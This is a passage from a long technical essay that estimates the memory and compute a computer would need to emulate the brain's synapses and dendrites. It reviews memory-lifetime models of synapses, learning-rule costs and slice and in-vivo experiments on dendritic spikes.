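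Bartol and colleagues have the better evidence on noise, because they measured it. Karbowski and Urban had no pairs to measure, so they assumed that the number of actin molecules, which form a spine's skeleton, varies randomly. For spines averaging 0.1 cubic micrometres, their formula gives a resolution of about a third of the average volume, and they apply the same absolute value to small and large spines. They obtain 2.7 to 2.8 bits for the volume of spines in the rat hippocampus, and doubling the resolution value would remove exactly one bit. Karbowski and Urban do have the better evidence on how spine sizes vary across brains.

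Neither study shows that a single spike conveys this much information. Transmitter release is random, so Bartol and colleagues infer that a synapse must average over many spikes to set its size so precisely. With release probability p, the number of spikes needed is at least (1 − p)/(p × 0.083²), which is 145 for p = 0.5 and about 1,300 for p = 0.1. That would take between 2 and 22 minutes at one spike per second, and between 15 minutes and more than two hours at the cortical average of 0.16 spikes per second.

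### Memory for the whole brain

At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would store 59 to 590 terabytes. Karbowski and Urban's range gives 24 to 425 terabytes. A computer would need about this much memory to hold the synaptic strengths, and 8 bits per number would be precise enough. The FLOP/s estimate doesn't change, because greater precision takes more bits but not more operations.

A list of strengths leaves out which neurons the synapses connect. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) allows 5 bytes to identify a neuron among tens of billions and 2 bytes to identify one of its contacts. Recording both ends of a synapse takes 14 bytes, or 9 if the list groups synapses by their sending neuron. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the wiring would fill 0.9 to 14 petabytes, roughly 15 to 24 times as much as the strengths. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory could hold all the strengths,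 but not the wiring at the upper estimate. An artificial network with regular layers avoids most of this extra storage because a weight's place in a table already shows which units it connects.

Wiring may also store memories. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, modelled a network that removes unused synapses and grows new ones elsewhere. It stored much more per synapse than a network that could only change the strengths of fixed connections. For example, if a synapse can form in any of ten places, its location alone can record log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits.

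A neuron may be able to recall far less than its synapses could store. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, modeled a neuron that must distinguish learned patterns from new ones. Each synapse had two possible strengths, so it could hold one bit, but the neuron could use at most about 0.115 bits per synapse. With many synapses, this figure fell in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. Much of the loss occurs because new memories overwrite old ones.

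### Why simple synapses forget

In the 1980s, models of memory suggested that a network could store a number of memories proportional to its size. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (Fusi, 2017) recounts that when a group led by the physicist Daniel Amit tried to build such a network on a chip, new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store almost nothing. The earlier calculations had allowed synaptic strengths to grow without limit, which is impossible in a physical device.

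A simple case shows the problem. Suppose N synapses each have two possible strengths, weak and strong. Every new memory assigns each synapse one of the two at random, and the synapse adopts it with probability q. After t further memories, a fraction of about e^(−qt) of the synapses have not changed again. The strength of the original memory, relative to the noise from all the others, is then approximately

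√N · q · e^(−qt),

a formula that *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* also uses. If the memory becomes unreadable when this ratio falls to 1, it lasts for ln(q√N)/q further memories.

With 100 million synapses and q = 0.1, the lifetime is about 70 memories. Doubling the number of synapses adds only three or four more, because the lifetime grows with the logarithm of N. Slower synapses, which have a smaller q, keep memories longer but record them more weakly, so lowering q helps only up to a point. The longest lifetime, about 3,700 memories, comes at q = 0.00027, where even a new memory is only 2.7 times as strong as the noise.

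Fusi reports that giving a synapse m levels of strength can extend memory lifetime by a factor of at most m², or 676 for 26 levels, but the lifetime still grows only logarithmically with N. New memories also become weaker by a factor of m. *The Impact of Sparse Coding on Memory Lifetimes* notes that storing each memory in only a small fraction of the synapses can also extend lifetimes.

### Synapses with hidden states

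In 2005, Fusi, Drew and Abbott proposed that synapses differ in how easily they change, as well as in how strong they are. In their cascade model, a synapse has two possible strengths, each with a series of hidden levels. When a synapse that is already strong receives another signal to strengthen, it moves to a deeper level, where it is less likely to weaken. Synapses at shallow levels record new memories, while those at deep levels preserve old ones.

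Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, which appeared in final form in 2016, went further with a chain of variables u₁, u₂, … uₘ in every synapse. The first is the strength itself, and the others represent slower chemical processes. In the middle of the chain, each variable follows

Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁,ₖ(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ,ₖ₊₁(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ).

Benna and Fusi compare this to a row of beakers joined by tubes. Cₖ is the width of a beaker, g is the width of a tube, and uₖ is the liquid level. Strengthening the synapse means pouring liquid into the first beaker, and the liquid gradually spreads along the row. Later changes disturb the first beaker most, and liquid flowing back from the others restores part of the old level.

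Each beaker in the row is twice as wide as the one before it, and each tube is half as wide, so each variable responds about four times more slowly than the one before. With ten variables, the slowest responds about 260,000 (4⁹) times more slowly than the fastest. If the first responds within a minute, the tenth takes about half a year.

Fusi's review gives the following scaling for memory strength and lifetime. The entries omit constant factors, so they show how performance grows with N but not how many memories a real brain could hold.

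| Synapse model | Variables per synapse | Strength of a new memory | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, fast | 1 | √N | log N |
| Two strengths, slow | 1 | about 1 | √N |
| Cascade | 1, with about log N states | √N / log N | √N / log N |
| Benna–Fusi chain | about log N | √(N / log N) | N / log N |

The cascade model makes new memories much stronger than slow two-state synapses do, and the memories last almost as long. The chain improves both strength and lifetime. It also comes close to the best possible performance for any synapse with a limited range, since Benna and Fusi showed that the strength of a memory cannot fall more slowly than √(N/t).

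### How much compute hidden states need

In the cascade model, updating a synapse takes a random draw and a comparison with the switching probability for its current level. By the earlier figure, the draw takes ten FLOPs. The comparison adds one, so each update takes about 11 FLOPs.

Calculating the flow between two neighbours in the chain takes a subtraction and a multiplication, and applying the net flow to a variable takes another three operations. Ten variables need about 50 FLOPs if they all update together. But the second variable needs updating only a quarter as often as the first, the third a sixteenth as often, and so on, so the average is 5 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …), or just under 7 FLOPs per update of the first variable, however long the chain. Benna and Fusi also tested variables with only a few discrete levels, which they rounded at random. Drawing a random number and making a comparison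 for each rounding would raise the average to about 21 FLOPs.

Memory increases more than compute does. At one byte per variable, ten variables for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses take 1 to 10 petabytes, 17 times the memory needed to store 4.7 bits per synapse. An electron microscope would not reveal this extra information unless it affected spine size, so 4.7 bits is not an upper limit on what a synapse stores.

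The case for hidden states is mainly theoretical and assumes that the brain stores a steady stream of unrelated memories and that circuits can read them almost perfectly. The chain also performs worse when strengthening and weakening are out of balance. Experiments give some support because synaptic changes consolidate in several phases, and Fusi cites models that need at least three variables to reproduce them. But these variables need not all be in the same synapse. Fast ones could be in the hippocampus and slow ones in the cortex, with repeated activity carrying memories from one to the other.

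A mixed population of simple synapses, some fast and some slow, gives the same scaling as the cascade model, although the cascade model performs better in absolute terms. *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory* reports that adding dendrites increases storage roughly in proportion to their number, without any change to the synapses. Some artificial networks also use hidden states. Networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1 keep a hidden number for each weight during training, and *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks* interprets that number as a measure of how hard the weight is to change.

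### A thousand molecular switches

Some people have taken the chemistry of synapses as evidence of much more computation. In 2010, when Stanford announced a new way to image synapses, Stephen Smith, a neuroscientist there, said that a synapse was more like a microprocessor than an on/off switch, and might contain about 1,000 molecular-scale switches. The imaging team had cut mouse cortex into very thin slices, stained them for a series of proteins and combined the images to map the proteins at individual synapses.

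Such images show what a synapse contains at one moment, but not molecules switching or a synapse carrying out a sequence of instructions as a microprocessor does. The figure of 1,000 is plausible as a rough count of parts. Fusi notes that researchers have identified more than 1,000 different proteins on the receiving side of excitatory synapses in mammals. Fewer than 10 per cent are receptors for neurotransmitters, which suggests that most of the others have signalling or regulatory roles. But this is a count of kinds of protein, some of which may only maintain the synapse.

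The best-studied candidate for a switch is CaMKII, an enzyme that calcium can activate. Between 5 and 30 CaMKII molecules are fixed in place in a spine, and each can be active or inactive. Thirty molecules could store 30 bits if each stored its own, but a molecule lasts only about 30 hours. In one theory, the memory survives because replacements adopt the state of the majority, so the whole group settles into one of two states. The group would then store a single bit, and the extra molecules would make that bit more reliable.

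Calculating compute from a correct count of independent switches also requires the rate at which they operate. A thousand switches that each change once an hour make 0.28 changes per second in total, which is lower than the spike rate of a synapse firing once per second. If each changed a thousand times per second, the total would be a million changes per second. Carlsmith cites a review by Upinder Bhalla that puts various chemical computations in synapses on timescales of seconds, which is much closer to the slow case. Estimates that count each protein as a processor need evidence that the proteins operate at a high rate, as well as evidence that there are many of them.

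### What tells a synapse to change

Slow chemical processes in a synapse can still depend on events that last milliseconds. In many experiments, a synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires within about 10 to 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakens if the order is reversed. Fusi describes a model by Graupner and Brunel that explains this with the calcium level in the spine. Each spike from either cell raises the level, which then decays within milliseconds. The synapse strengthens while calcium is above a high threshold, and weakens while it is between that threshold and a lower one. When the sending cell fires first, its delayed calcium contribution coincides with the receiving cell's, and the total passes the high threshold.

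A simulator can use the decay equation to calculate how long calcium stayed above each threshold, instead of tracking the level every millisecond. If each exponential or logarithm takes ten FLOPs, a simplified version takes about 45 FLOPs per spike. Spikes in the receiving cell also require updates, so if both cells fire at the same rate, the compute is about 90 FLOPs per synaptic event. Most of this is avoidable at low firing rates, because few of one cell's spikes occur close to a spike in the other. If the two cells fire independently once per second, only about 4 per cent of one cell's spikes fall within 20 milliseconds of a spike in the other.

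A timing-based rule adjusts a synapse when the two cells it connects are active together, whether or not the result was useful. Artificial networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backward through the layers from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The brain has no obvious way to do this, because a synapse would need information about distant errors and the strengths of other synapses, and that information would arrive after the activity that caused the error. Chemicals such as dopamine can signal success or failure, but they act slowly and on many cells at once.

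Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, review models in which dendrites supply the missing signal. A neuron with separate compartments can represent its own activity in one place and a prediction or an error in another, where nearby synapses have access to it. In a model by Urbanczik and Senn, the dendrite learns to predict the firing of the cell body. Each synapse on the dendrite changes in proportion to

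[φ(u) − φ(v*)] · r.

Here u is the voltage at the cell body, v* is the voltage that the dendrite alone would produce there, φ converts voltage into a firing rate, and r is the firing rate of the sending cell. Suppose the dendrite's input would make the cell fire 5 times per second, but a teaching signal raises this to 8. The difference of 3 strengthens the active synapses, and learning stops once the dendrite's input alone makes the cell fire 8 times per second.

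In this model, the error is represented only as the difference between two voltages. Other models in the review represent the error in a separate compartment, where an electrode could in principle measure it directly. Such neurons can approximate backpropagation when linked in suitable circuits, using only information available at each synapse.

Von Hünerbein and colleagues conclude that dendritic compartments are necessary for powerful learning of this local, continuous kind. That may be true of the brain, but it does not follow for a computer, which can send an error to any weight in its memory. Simulating the compartments also takes little arithmetic. In the Urbanczik–Senn model, a program can use about 25 FLOPs to calculate the error once for the whole dendrite, then apply it to every synapse there. For 10¹¹ neurons at 1,000 steps per second, that comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Each synapse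 needs one or two more FLOPs when a spike arrives.

### Carlsmith's budget for learning

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, the same range as for transmission. With 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If both allowances apply in full, learning doubles the total for synapses. The range for learning is based partly on expert opinion and partly on the compute that known learning methods need.

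| Learning method | Compute, as Carlsmith estimates it | Doubt about its use in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rules, based on joint activity | 3–5 FLOPs per update | May be too weak for complex tasks |
| Benna–Fusi chain | 2–30 times that of a one-variable synapse | Mainly theoretical support |
| Gradient descent, as in backpropagation | About twice that of a network that does not learn | No agreed biological mechanism |
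| Second-order gradient methods | Rises steeply with network size | No known proposal for how the brain could do it |
| Keeping random changes that bring reward | Less than twice that of a network that does not learn | May need more experience than people do |

The upper figure for the Benna–Fusi chain is probably too high. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 variables to each synapse of an artificial network, and its running time increased by only 1.5 to 2 times. Updating the slow variables less often, as in the calculation above, may be one way to keep the increase small.

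Structural changes are even rarer. Carlsmith cites a finding that adult mice lose and replace 3 to 5 per cent of their spines over two weeks. At 4 per cent, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would replace about 3 million per second. Even if each replacement took a million FLOPs, this would add only 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a third of the lowest estimate for transmission.

Estimates would be higher if learning required continuous calculation at every synapse. If every synapse needed an update each millisecond, the chain model, at 7 FLOPs per update, would take 7 × 10¹⁷ to 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Konrad Kording, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate, but does not treat ignorance of how the brain learns as evidence that it needs more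 compute.

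## Experiments on dendrites in brain tissue outside the body

How much compute dendrites add to an estimate depends on which operations their branches can perform. Most of the direct evidence comes from slices of living brain tissue. Experimenters cut an animal's brain, or tissue that surgeons have removed from a patient, into slices about a third of a millimetre thick and keep them in a warm, oxygenated salt solution. The neurons keep working for hours, although the cutting severs many of their connections.

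An experimenter can seal a glass pipette onto a cell body or a thick dendrite to record the voltage there, inject current or fill the cell with dye. Thin branches, which receive most of the excitatory synapses, are usually too fine for a pipette, so the experimenter activates synapses on the branch and records the effect at the cell body. A small electrode beside the branch can activate them by exciting nearby axons. A more precise method is uncaging, in which the experimenter bathes the slice in glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, bound to a molecule that keeps it inactive, and then frees it with a laser. According to *Low throughput screening in neuroscience*, a flash of 0.5 to 1 ms frees glutamate in a spot less than about 2 micrometres wide, and experimenters adjust the laser until the resulting current matches that of natural release. Uncaging bypasses the end of the axon, so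 these inputs never fail at random and show no depression or facilitation.

### How clustered inputs start a local spike

When neighbouring synapses are active together, current through their AMPA receptors raises the local voltage enough to unblock some of the NMDA receptors. Current through these raises the voltage further, which unblocks more of them, until the voltage approaches 0 mV, where current through the receptors stops. This event, called an NMDA spike, ends as transmitter leaves the receptors.

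The formula for the NMDA receptor's voltage gate shows how this changes the way inputs add up. Suppose a patch of dendrite rests at −70 mV and has only two currents, a constant leak and the current through its NMDA receptors. If g is the NMDA conductance that the inputs open, in multiples of the leak conductance, the voltage V settles where the two currents balance:

g × (0 − V)/(1 + 0.28e^(−0.062V)) = V + 70.

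Solving this for one input, and then for two equal inputs together, gives three different results depending on their strength.

| g for each input | Voltage rise from one | Twice that rise | Actual rise from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 mV | 3.4 mV | 3.7 mV |
| 2 | 9.3 mV | 18.6 mV | 43 mV |
| 5 | 50 mV | 101 mV | 61 mV |

Weak inputs add almost linearly. Medium inputs together produce more than twice the sum of their separate effects, and strong inputs produce much less than the sum because one alone brings the voltage close to its maximum. The response is an S-shaped function of input strength. The calculation leaves out AMPA receptors, sodium channels and the spread of current along the branch, all of which affect where the steep part of the curve lies.

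### Summation within and between branches

In 2004, Polsky, Mel and Schiller tested whether real branches follow such a rule. They recorded at the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex, in brain slices from young rats. They placed two stimulating electrodes beside thin dendrites, activated each alone and then both together, and compared the combined response with the sum of the separate ones. A calcium-sensitive dye showed which stretch of dendrite each electrode had activated, usually 3 to 8 micrometres long. Each stimulus was normally a pair of pulses 20 ms apart.

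On a single branch, weak inputs added linearly. Once the response at the cell body reached about 3.3 mV, two nearby inputs together produced about 2.6 times the sum of their separate responses. With still stronger stimuli, the combined response fell slightly below that sum, usually because one input alone had set off a local spike. The effect depended on where the inputs were.

| Position of the two inputs | Combined response to moderate stimuli |
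|---|---|
| Same branch, less than 40 micrometres apart | About 2.6 times the sum |
| Same branch, 45 to 80 micrometres apart | About 1.3 times the sum, and only at higher voltages |
| Same branch, more than 80 micrometres apart | Close to the sum |
| Either side of a branch point, 30 to 50 micrometres apart | Close to the sum |
| Different branches | Close to the sum |

A drug that blocks NMDA receptors removed the extra response in seven of ten cells and reduced it by about 80 per cent in the other three. Inputs up to 40 ms apart could reinforce one another, but the effect weakened when the gap exceeded 15 to 25 ms.

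These results fit the formula for a branched neuron, which applies a separate rule to each subunit. They rule out a model in which the neuron adds all its inputs and applies one rule to the total. The review *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* treats the results as experimental support for earlier theories that a pyramidal neuron works like a two-layer network.

But the subunits were smaller than the theories had assumed. Earlier models applied one rule to each thin branch, while in the experiment each subunit was a window of a few tens of micrometres that could be anywhere along a branch. If a dendrite has 1.5 synapses per micrometre, a neuron's 7,000 synapses occupy about 4,700 micrometres, or 117 stretches of 40 micrometres. That is close to the 100 subunits assumed in the first section, so the term for dendrites stays at about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with updates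 every millisecond.

Subunits vary in size between types of dendrite. *Two-Photon Uncaging of Glutamate* describes experiments on pyramidal cells in the hippocampus, where the main dendrite responded nonlinearly only when simultaneous inputs were clustered within 20 micrometres. Inputs spread over more than 100 micrometres added linearly. The thin side branches responded nonlinearly to both arrangements, so a whole side branch may act as one subunit. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi, 2023) cites simulations in which pyramidal neurons had substantially fewer functional subunits than branches, and inhibition could change the number. A count of 100 subunits could therefore be too high for many cells.

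NMDA spikes may also be harder to trigger in human neurons. When experimenters stimulated pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, fewer than 30 per cent of the human cells showed a nonlinear response that depended on NMDA receptors, compared with more than 70 per cent of mouse cells. The human responses were highly variable, which weakens the comparison.

### The order of inputs

The effect of two inputs on the same branch can also depend on which comes first. In 2010, Branco, Clark and Häusser used uncaging to activate a set of points along one dendrite in different orders. Medical Xpress' *Single neurons can detect sequences* (2010) shows one of their cells, from the visual cortex of a mouse, which had a different electrical response to each sequence. The cell responded most when the inputs ran inwards, from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, and less when they ran outwards.

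Differences in delay alone can produce part of this preference. Suppose three inputs take 6, 4 and 2 ms to affect the cell body, with the farthest taking longest. If they occur 2 ms apart, from the tip inward, all three effects arrive at 6 ms and add up. In the reverse order, they arrive at 2, 6 and 10 ms and overlap less. *Dendritic heterosynaptic plasticity arises from calcium-based input learning* also states that a passive dendrite always favours the inward order.

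NMDA receptors strengthen the preference for inward sequences. A given current raises the voltage more near the thin tip than close to the cell body, so a sequence that begins at the tip unblocks NMDA receptors early, and later inputs produce larger responses. *Generation of directional selectivity by individual thin dendrites in neocortical pyramidal neurons* reported a separate slice experiment in which the inward order produced responses about 1.5 times as large as the outward order. The experimenters also applied an inhibitory transmitter close to the cell body, timed to arrive before the outward sequence but after the inward one, as inhibition might if an object moved across the field of view. This raised the ratio to about 2.1.

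Telling inward from outward sequences is a much more limited ability than recognising any sequence. Eight inputs can occur in 40,320 orders, and a single voltage at the cell body cannot reliably distinguish them all. *History-Dependent Excitability as a Single-Cell Substrate of Transient Memory for Information Discrimination* describes Branco's result as a consistent preference for inward patterns and suggests that other ion channels might allow more flexible discrimination. A branch would have to change its synapses to learn to prefer an outward sequence.

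A program can reproduce the passive part by delaying each input, which takes memory but no extra arithmetic. The NMDA part requires neighbouring subunits to exchange current. Calculating the current across each border and applying it to both sides takes about four FLOPs per time-step, compared with 11 for the subunit itself. Sensitivity to input order therefore raises the term for dendrites by roughly a third.

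### Inputs to the top and bottom of the cell

A layer 5 pyramidal neuron has short dendrites around its cell body and one long dendrite that rises to the surface of the cortex and ends in a tuft of branches. In sensory areas, the lower dendrites typically receive signals from the senses, while the tuft receives more feedback from higher areas, as Makarov and colleagues explain. A signal from the tuft almost dies away before it reaches the cell body. The upper dendrite can generate calcium spikes that do reach the cell body, but the threshold for starting one is high.

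Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999) placed pipettes at the cell body and at two points along the upper dendrite of such neurons, also in slices. They injected brief currents into the dendrite to imitate synaptic input. A current too weak to start a calcium spike had little effect at the cell body. A brief current into the cell body made the neuron fire one spike, which travelled back up the dendrite. When the two currents came within several milliseconds of each other, the returning spike and the weak dendritic input together started a calcium spike, and the neuron fired a burst. Inhibition of the dendrite could prevent the calcium spike and leave only the single spike.

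The mechanism lets the neuron signal that input to its lower dendrites has coincided with input to its tuft. Larkum and colleagues proposed that the cortex uses it to associate information arriving in different layers. The experiment showed that the coupling is possible and how precise the timing must be, but the currents came from pipettes rather than from two sets of synapses.

This interaction between the spike and the tuft also takes little arithmetic to imitate. A program needs the tuft's voltage, the time of the last spike and a calcium threshold that is lower for a few milliseconds after that spike. Checking the time and comparing the voltage with the threshold takes about three FLOPs per time-step, or 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons at 1,000 steps per second. This is an overestimate, because most cells in the brain are not layer 5 pyramidal neurons.

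### Human dendrites that respond less to stronger input

*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports that more excitatory input to a dendrite can produce a smaller response, unlike in every case so far. The team studied tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. Layers 2 and 3 of the cortex are unusually thick in humans, and the cell bodies in the sample lay about 850 micrometres below the surface on average. A steady voltage in these dendrites fell to 37 per cent of its value over 195 micrometres, so only about 1 per cent would remain after 850.

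Gidon and colleagues placed one pipette on the cell body and another on the dendrite, then injected a steady current into the dendrite. When the injection site was far enough from the cell body, the current often produced spikes that began in the dendrite. These spikes persisted in all four cells tested with a sodium-channel blocker but disappeared in all five tested with cadmium, which blocks calcium channels. At threshold, the spikes were about 44 mV high and 4.4 ms wide. They made the cell body fire in 17 of 37 cells and stayed in the dendrite in the other 20.

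The spikes were tallest when the current was only just strong enough to start them. In 12 dendrites, their height declined with stronger current approximately as

A = e^(−(I − 1)/0.39) for I ≥ 1,

where I is the current as a multiple of its threshold and A is the height relative to its maximum. At 1.5 times the threshold the spike was 28 per cent of its full height, and at twice the threshold only 8 per cent. In one neuron, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes into the dendrite made the cell body fire, but neither weaker nor stronger currents did. Injecting more current directly into the cell body had the usual effect of producing more spikes.

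The effect on the cell's output was less common than the effect on the dendritic spike. Of the 12 cells in which repeated dendritic spikes made the cell body fire, four fired less as the dendritic current increased. The dendritic spikes appeared in tissue from several cortical areas and from both groups of patients, so epilepsy is unlikely to have caused them.

### Exclusive-or in a single dendrite

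A dendrite with this response could in principle compute exclusive-or, making the cell fire for either of two inputs alone but not for both. A point neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ cannot do this. The threshold must be positive for the cell to stay silent when neither input is active. Each weight must be at least θ for the cell to fire for either input alone, so w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ. The cell must then also fire when both inputs are active.

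Ordinary dendritic spikes do not solve this problem if all the inputs are excitatory, because adding an input never reduces the response. Gidon's spikes can solve it, for example when each input supplies exactly the threshold current, the two currents add, and the cell body fires if the dendritic spike reaches half its full height.

| First input | Second input | Total current | Height of dendritic spike | Cell fires? |
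|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | No |
| On | Off | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| Off | On | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| On | On | 2 | 8% | No |

Each input on its own must be between 1 and 1.27 (1 + 0.39 ln 2) times the threshold. A weaker input starts no dendritic spike, and a stronger one starts a spike too small to make the cell fire. Inhibition might help to keep the total drive in that range.

Gidon and colleagues demonstrated exclusive-or in a simulated neuron, not in the human tissue itself. In the tissue recordings, current came from one pipette, so there were no two separate inputs. The simulated neuron had two groups of 25 excitatory synapses on its upper dendrite. Either group alone produced a large dendritic spike, and both together produced a much smaller one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses restored the large spike. The simulated dendrite was given the response curve measured in tissue,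 so the simulation showed what would follow from that curve if synapses acted on the dendrite as the pipette did. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes simultaneous inputs as blocking the dendritic spike, without mentioning that this step came from a model.

A program can compute exclusive-or in four FLOPs by adding the two inputs, checking whether the total is at least one and whether it is at least two, and subtracting the second result from the first. Computing the full curve for Gidon's spikes takes about 13 FLOPs, close to the 11 already allowed for each subunit. The discovery therefore extends the list of functions a dendrite might perform but raises the compute estimate only slightly.

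### Narrow points in dendrites

Kelly, Döngi and colleagues (2026) report in *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons* that the shaft of a dendrite has short, very narrow sections. Neuroscientists have usually modelled the shaft as a fairly smooth cable. The study counted a constriction wherever the diameter abruptly fell by at least half and then recovered to at least 75 per cent of its earlier value. Most constrictions are too narrow for ordinary light microscopes to resolve.

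Kelly and colleagues chemically expanded tissue from the mouse hippocampus to 3.8 times its size and traced six whole granule cell dendrites. These had 35 constrictions, on average 330 nanometres wide and 1.4 micrometres long. Similar structures appeared in live tissue and under electron microscopy, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of preservation. Five pyramidal neurons from the mouse cortex had 11 to 16 constrictions each, mostly on the upper dendrite, with an average width of 169 nanometres. Constrictions in five human cortical neurons averaged 146 nanometres in width. Kelly and colleagues describe the human constrictions as somewhat wider than the mouse ones, but by these averages they are narrower.

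The electrical resistance along a cylinder is proportional to its length divided by the square of its diameter. A section 200 nanometres wide therefore has 25 times the resistance of an equally long section one micrometre wide. In a simplified model neuron, Kelly and colleagues added up to seven such constrictions between the cell body and a distant synapse. The voltage at the synapse rose by 10 to 49 per cent, depending on the number of constrictions, because less current could escape. The signal at the cell body fell by 1.4 to 14 per cent. When several distant inputs arrived together, their combined effect at the cell body was about the sum of their separate effects without constrictions, but only 77 per cent of that sum with seven.

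Uncaging experiments on mouse granule cells gave results in the same direction. Inputs about 80 micrometres from the cell body produced a combined response 1.14 times the sum of their individual responses, while for inputs about 195 micrometres away the ratio was 0.82. The distant sites also needed fewer inputs to start a local calcium signal, and blocking NMDA receptors raised the number needed.

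This comparison was between near and far sites, not between dendrites with and without constrictions. The granule cells' dendrites also taper, from an average of 0.80 micrometres near the cell body to 0.54 beyond 200 micrometres, which by itself more than doubles the resistance per unit length. The evidence for the constrictions themselves is much stronger than the evidence that they affect computation. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link, since no tool yet exists to remove constrictions selectively.

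Even if every constriction separates two compartments, 11 to 16 constrictions would divide a mouse cortical neuron into only 12 to 17 compartments, far fewer than the 100 subunits already assumed. Constrictions could make existing subunits more independent without adding many new ones. Kelly and colleagues speculate that each compartment in human neurons might generate its own local spikes. The sublinear summation they measured could also be useful, as it was in the saturating branches that Cazé and colleagues modelled.

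### Input patterns chosen by the experimenter

Slice experiments show what a dendrite can do when an experimenter chooses the inputs. Polsky, Mel and Schiller activated two groups of synapses within 40 micrometres of each other, and Branco, Clark and Häusser activated synapses in order along one branch. A working brain may seldom produce either pattern. Goetz, Groen and colleagues noted in *Synaptic input patterns triggering local dendritic spikes in vivo* (2015) that the pattern of input to a whole neuron in a living animal was still largely inaccessible to experiment.

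A rough calculation shows that local spikes would be common in a quiet cortex only if neighbouring synapses tended to be active together. Suppose that a local spike needs ten inputs within 40 ms on a 40-micrometre stretch with 60 synapses, and that the synapses are active independently. If each synapse receives one spike per second, an average of 2.4 inputs arrive in any 40 ms. The chance that at least nine more inputs follow a given one within 40 ms is about 0.0009, so a stretch reaches the threshold about every 20 seconds. A neuron with 117 such stretches would have about six local spikes per second by chance alone. At the cortical average of 0.16 spikes per second, the whole neuron would have about one local spike per month.

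Background activity could also change how inputs add. Polsky and colleagues kept most of their stimuli too weak to make the neuron fire, and tested only one branch or a pair of branches at a time. In *Integration of Subthreshold and Suprathreshold Excitatory Barrages along the Somatodendritic Axis*, Oviedo and Reyes (2012) injected layer 5 neurons in rat slices with irregular currents that mimicked a stream of synaptic inputs. While the cells were silent, small inputs added linearly and larger ones produced more than their sum. Once the cells were firing repeatedly, inputs combined in more varied ways, and near the cell body their combined effect on firing was less than the sum of their separate effects.

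Newer methods can activate more of the cell at once. Xiao, Yadav and Jayant (2024), in *Probing multiplexed basal dendritic computations using two-photon 3D holographic uncaging*, split laser light among several branches and tested neurons at rest and in a state designed to resemble activity in a living brain. Dendritic nonlinearities affected the timing and rate of the neurons' spikes in both states. This answers the objection that such effects occur only in silent cells, but the experimenters still chose which synapses to activate.

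Even less is known about the human calcium spikes under natural conditions. Larkum, who led the study with Gidon, said in a news item from ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, that information was missing about how these dendrites operate "when the whole brain is active".

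## Recordings from neurons in living animals

In a living animal, a dendrite receives its inputs from natural brain activity, so recordings can show how often dendritic spikes occur and whether they change what the neuron sends to other cells. These recordings are difficult to make because a pipette that punctures a thin dendrite soon kills it if the animal moves. Anaesthesia or restraint prevents the movement but also alters the brain's activity.

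### Dendritic spikes in freely moving rats

For *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats*, Moore, Ravassard and colleagues (2017) implanted nine rats with tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires that normally pick up spikes from nearby cell bodies. The brain's supporting cells gradually grow a sheath around the implant. Moore and colleagues propose that this sheath occasionally traps an intact piece of dendrite against the wire tips and seals both off from the surrounding fluid, so the wires record the dendrite's voltage without piercing it. The 194 tetrodes produced 25 such recordings, which lasted between one hour and four days.

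The spikes in these recordings were about 4.3 ms wide at half height, several times wider than spikes at a cell body, and rose too fast to be calcium spikes. During deep sleep, the median rate was 7.1 spikes per second for dendrites and 1.65 for cell bodies. When the rats moved about, the medians were 12.8 for dendrites and 1.99 for the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons. According to the paper's summary, dendrites fired at five times the rate of cell bodies in sleep and ten times during exploration, but the medians for moving rats differ by a factor of only about 6.4.

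Even the lower ratio implies far more dendritic activity than independent inputs would produce. By the rough calculation in the previous section, a 40-micrometre stretch whose synapses each received one spike per second would have an NMDA spike about every 20 seconds. The rates in the rats are 140 to 260 times higher. The comparison is loose because the recorded spikes were probably sodium spikes, which may need fewer inputs, and some may have started elsewhere on the branch.

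The ratio compares dendrites and cell bodies from different neurons. No recording captured both a dendrite and its own cell body, so the trapped dendrites could have belonged to unusually active cells. Moore and colleagues also found their dendrites by looking for broad, large spikes, which would tend to miss quiet ones. Some of the spikes could have begun at the cell body and travelled back up the dendrite. In a simulated neuron, spikes that began in the far dendrites matched the recorded shapes well, while spikes travelling back from the cell body matched only some of them. Other evidence supports the high rates. They were similar at all depths and did not drift over hours or days, as they probably would have if the dendrites had been damaged.

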